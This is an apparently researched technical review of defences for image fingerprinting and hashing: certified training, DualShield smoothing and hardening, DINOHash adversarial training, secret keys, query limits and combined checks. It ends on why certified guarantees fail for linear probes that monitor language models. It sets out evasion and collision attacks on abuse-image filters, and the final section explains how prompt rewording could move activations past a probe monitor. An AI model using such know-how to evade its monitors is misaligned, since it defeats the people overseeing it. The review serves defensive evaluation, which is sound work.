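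A high AUROC does not guarantee few false matches at the threshold a system uses. In *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the PhotoDNA-based version of CertPHash matched 5.9% of 2,000 unrelated image pairs, and a PDQ-based version matched all of them. Even at 5.9%, an innocent photograph checked against 1,000 stored pictures would produce about 59 false matches. Sun and colleagues used one threshold for every hash, which may explain part of this result. But a hash that matches everything would earn a perfect certificate against evasion, so such a certificate means little without a false-match rate.

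### Smoothing the match decision with noise

Sun and colleagues propose DualShield, a defence that works with existing hashes and needs no retraining. One part, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to both the stored picture and the upload before comparing them. It repeats the process thousands of times with fresh noise and accepts the majority result. The other part, hardening, alters a picture before it is published so that later copies are harder to push across the match threshold.

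Smoothing permits a proof because a small change to the upload has little effect on the collection of noisy versions. If nearly all of the comparisons matched before the change, most of them must still match afterwards. The certified radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise strength, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of comparisons that match. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, which means no guarantee, and a share of 90% gives 1.28. With σ = 0.1, a share of 90% would give a radius of 0.128.

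Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 and 5,000 comparisons. Even if all 5,000 match, the true share could be slightly below 100%, so the cautious estimate (allowing a 0.1% chance of error) is:

p = 0.001^(1/5000) ≈ 0.9986

R = 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.9986) ≈ 0.2993

This is the largest radius that the test could produce. It is also the average reported for seven of the eight hashes, including the PDQ-based hash that matched every unrelated pair. The eighth, NeuralHash, averaged 0.2987. The averages are nearly identical because the hashes reached the test's ceiling, so they don't show that the hashes are equally robust.

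### How large is a radius of 0.3?

The radius is a straight-line distance, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The test pictures measured 512 by 512 pixels, so each had 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values. If an attacker spread the permitted change evenly, each value would change by:

0.2993 / √786,432 × 255 ≈ 0.09 steps

That is less than a tenth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. An attacker could instead concentrate the change, for instance by altering about 5,800 values, less than 1% of those in the picture, by one full step each.

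The attacks in the experiments were hundreds of times larger. The table averages the white-box results over all eight hashes.

| Size of change | Average change per colour value | Multiple of the certified radius | Evasion without DualShield | Evasion with DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 steps | 134 | 95.9% | 0.09% |
| 90 | 26 steps | 301 | 99.9% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 52 steps | 601 | 100% | 30.8% |

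Over all three sizes, DualShield cut white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8% and black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%. The middle row corresponds to a change of about 0.1 per value, the limit that Madden and colleagues set on visible changes. The proof covers none of these attacks, so the evidence for most of DualShield's practical value is experimental, and a better attack could overturn it.

The white-box attacker knew about the defence, but Sun and colleagues describe altering each picture first and then testing it against fresh noise. An attack that accounted for the noise from the start might succeed more often. The black-box attacker had at most 1,500 queries per picture, whereas Jain and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand for a typical picture in their attacks on PDQ. The 1.3% is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can run the hash privately.

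### What DualShield costs

Smoothing alone lowered white-box evasion only to 43.8% and black-box evasion to 18.0%, so hardening provides much of the protection. But hardening changes the published picture, often visibly. For the six learned hashes without certified training, the average structural similarity between the original and hardened pictures ranged from 0.63 to 0.74. The altered pictures in the collision attack on NeuralHash averaged 0.96, so by this measure the defence can change a picture more than an attack does. The two CertPHash versions needed much smaller changes.

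DualShield can also make ordinary edits more effective at evasion. With DualShield, the copy detector SSCD missed 79% of slightly cropped copies, up from 2%, and 69% of slightly rotated copies, up from 1%. An uploader could exploit this without knowing any machine learning. The increases were much smaller for most of the other hashes.

Only someone who controls a picture before it circulates, such as a news publisher or the operator of an image generator, can harden it. Hardening cannot protect a reference set of known abuse images, because copies of them are already circulating. Smoothing also needs noisy versions of the stored picture, which a platform cannot make from a fingerprint. An organisation that lawfully holds the pictures would have to compute thousands of noisy codes for each one and share those instead.

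DualShield also has no specific defence against targeted collisions. Sun and colleagues checked that unrelated pictures did not start to match by accident, but did not test an attacker trying to make them match.

### DINOHash and adversarial training

Adversarial training gives no provable guarantee of robustness, but it adds no computation when the system compares images. *ARIA Adversarially Robust Image Attribution for Content Provenance* (Andriushchenko, 2022) uses it to defend provenance fingerprints. The paper assumes that attackers know the whole model, because C2PA recommends computing fingerprints on the user's device.

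DINOHash is a later attempt, built on the public image encoder DINOv2. *DINOHash* presents it as an openly released tool that traces AI-generated images and resists both ordinary edits and attacks. According to *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), it reduces DINOv2's embedding from 768 numbers to 96 and records the sign of each.

The first training method rewarded the network for giving an attacked picture the same code as the original. The network learned to give every picture the same code, which satisfied that goal perfectly. The revised method required the attacked picture's code to match the code the network had given the original before adversarial training, which preserved the differences between pictures.

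Singhi and colleagues write that this training makes evasion and collisions extremely difficult, even for someone who has the model. In their test, DINOHash scored 62.0% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps, and 64.8% with up to 8 steps. NeuralHash scored almost zero in both cases. They do not state what the percentages measure. If they are shares of matching bits, 62% would be about 60 of the 96 bits, and two unrelated codes agree on about 48, so a system strict enough to avoid false matches would probably fail to match the altered image to its original.

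Judging by the scores, the attack also seems to have been weaker than it could have been. Every change permitted at 4 steps is also permitted at 8, so a well-tuned attack should do at least as much damage with the larger limit. The same paper's detector of AI-generated images had a similar oddity. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 64.4% on untouched pictures but 84.5% on attacked ones, even though a working attack should lower accuracy.

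In later tests without DualShield, Sun and colleagues evaded DINOHash in every white-box attempt. Their smallest attack changed the colour values by 12 steps on average, which is more than DINOHash was trained to resist. The result therefore does not directly contradict the earlier one, but it does show that the protection does not extend far beyond the training limit.

The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues tested ordinary alterations. DINOHash ranked the right picture first for 76.9% of altered copies, but only 23.7% passed the strict match threshold, compared with 61.2% for the smaller version of DINOv2. DINOHash's short code probably accounts for some of the gap, because detection also fell when they converted DINOv2's embedding to 256 bits. The test cannot separate the effect of the short code from that of adversarial training.

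CLIP provides better evidence that adversarial training can help other tools. The version that Croce and colleagues trained kept most of its accuracy under attack and improved on ordinary pictures. They also report strong results in searching for similar images under attack, which they consider especially relevant to detecting unsafe images and filtering datasets. A developer could put such an encoder into an existing filter, but would have to choose new thresholds and measure the errors again.

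### Keeping part of the system secret

An attacker cannot compute the gradients of a secret model, but adding a secret step to a public encoder gives much less protection. Kazempourradi and colleagues evaded their secretly keyed version of DINOv2 in every white-box attempt, and an attack prepared only on public models also evaded it.

Singhi and colleagues propose encrypting the reference set so that no single party can read it. The system compares codes while they remain encrypted and reveals only whether something matched. The researchers write that this makes targeted collisions impossible, but an attacker who has a copy of a registered picture can compute its code with the public DINOHash model. Encryption therefore protects stored codes only when the attacker doesn't have the pictures they came from. Encrypted search is also slow, taking more than 100 seconds for 1,000 entries on a computer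 without a graphics processor, although several computers could share the work.

Query limits help only when the function stays on the company's server, so they suit hosted concept detectors and provenance services with private models. They are irrelevant to most dataset filters because someone who plants a picture on the web usually gets no answer from the filter.

Madden and colleagues tested their defence, which randomly changes the codes, only against an attacker with about 5,000 queries. An attacker who can repeat the same query many times can average out the changes if they are fresh each time, and one who has the software can compute the code without them. The defence therefore works best with a secret model and a strict query limit.

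### Adding a second fingerprint or check

A second fingerprint can reduce missed matches or false matches, depending on how the system combines the two results. Suppose each fingerprint misses 10% of altered copies and falsely matches one unrelated pair in a million, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed copies | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Either fingerprint must match | 1% | About 2 in a million |
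| Both fingerprints must match | 19% | 1 in a trillion |

Apple's plan required both fingerprints to match, to prevent false accusations. A provenance service that sends every match to a reader might prefer to accept a match on either one.

An attacker can try to fool both fingerprints at once, so figures that assume independent errors are too optimistic under attack. Fingerprints work best together when they have different weaknesses. In tests on 30 video clips, Kazempourradi and colleagues made tiny pixel changes that evaded two learned fingerprints on every clip, but four hand-designed fingerprints still matched every time. Simple changes to the picture's layout defeated most of the hand-designed fingerprints, while one of the learned fingerprints tolerated these changes better. The benchmark did not test both kinds of change together.

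Another kind of second check looks for matching details in the two pictures. It performed poorly against near-copies in the benchmark. It should do much better against a forged match between pictures with nothing in common, but the benchmark didn't test that. The check also needs the original picture, which a provenance service or model developer may have but a platform scanning for abuse images usually doesn't.

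For concept detectors, the closest equivalent is Anthropic's combination of a probe and a separate language model. Its evidence is the most realistic of any combined system here, although testers found one serious weakness.

### Which tools can use each defence?

Human review can stop a false match from causing harm, but reviewers never see items the system missed. Review suits memorization checks especially well because a reviewer can compare the output directly with the training item. Reviewers of a large training dataset can check only a small sample or flagged items. None of these studies measured how well reviewers cope when an attacker floods them with false matches.

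| Defence | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training | Yes, with proof against evasion by small pixel changes | Provenance lookup, dataset filters and memorization checks for images |
| Smoothing | Yes, but possibly not with the strongest attack | The same three, if the operator has the reference pictures |
| Hardening | Yes, together with smoothing | Provenance lookup, for pictures not yet published |
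| Adversarial training | Yes, with mixed results | Any of the four that uses an image encoder |
| Secret key on a public encoder | Yes, and evasion still succeeded | Provenance lookup, mainly for privacy |
| Query limits | Partly, in attacks with 1,500 to 5,000 queries | Provenance lookup and concept detectors on a private server |
| Random changes to codes | Only with about 5,000 queries | Provenance lookup with a private model |
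| Second check | Yes for Anthropic's combined system, no for matching details in pictures | All four |
| Human review | Not in these studies | All four, for flagged items |

### Why the proofs do not yet protect text

The proofs for image hashes rely on small numerical changes to pixels. Text has no equivalent, since replacing one word can change a sentence's meaning completely. A linear probe does have an exact certified radius, but it applies to the model's activations rather than to the user's prompt:

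radius = |score| / length of the weight vector

The probe in the earlier example had weights (0.5, −1, 0.25, 2), a vector of length about 2.30. A state with a score of 2.5 therefore has a radius of 2.5 / 2.30, or about 1.08, and no smaller change to the activations can switch off the alarm.

Users can change the activations only through the prompt, though, and a single new word might move them by more than 1.08. Turning this radius into a guarantee about prompts would require a limit on how far any permitted rewording could move the activations, and calculating that limit means tracking the possible changes through the whole language model. The network behind CertPHash's 100% result has about 3 million parameters, while the models that these probes monitor typically have billions.
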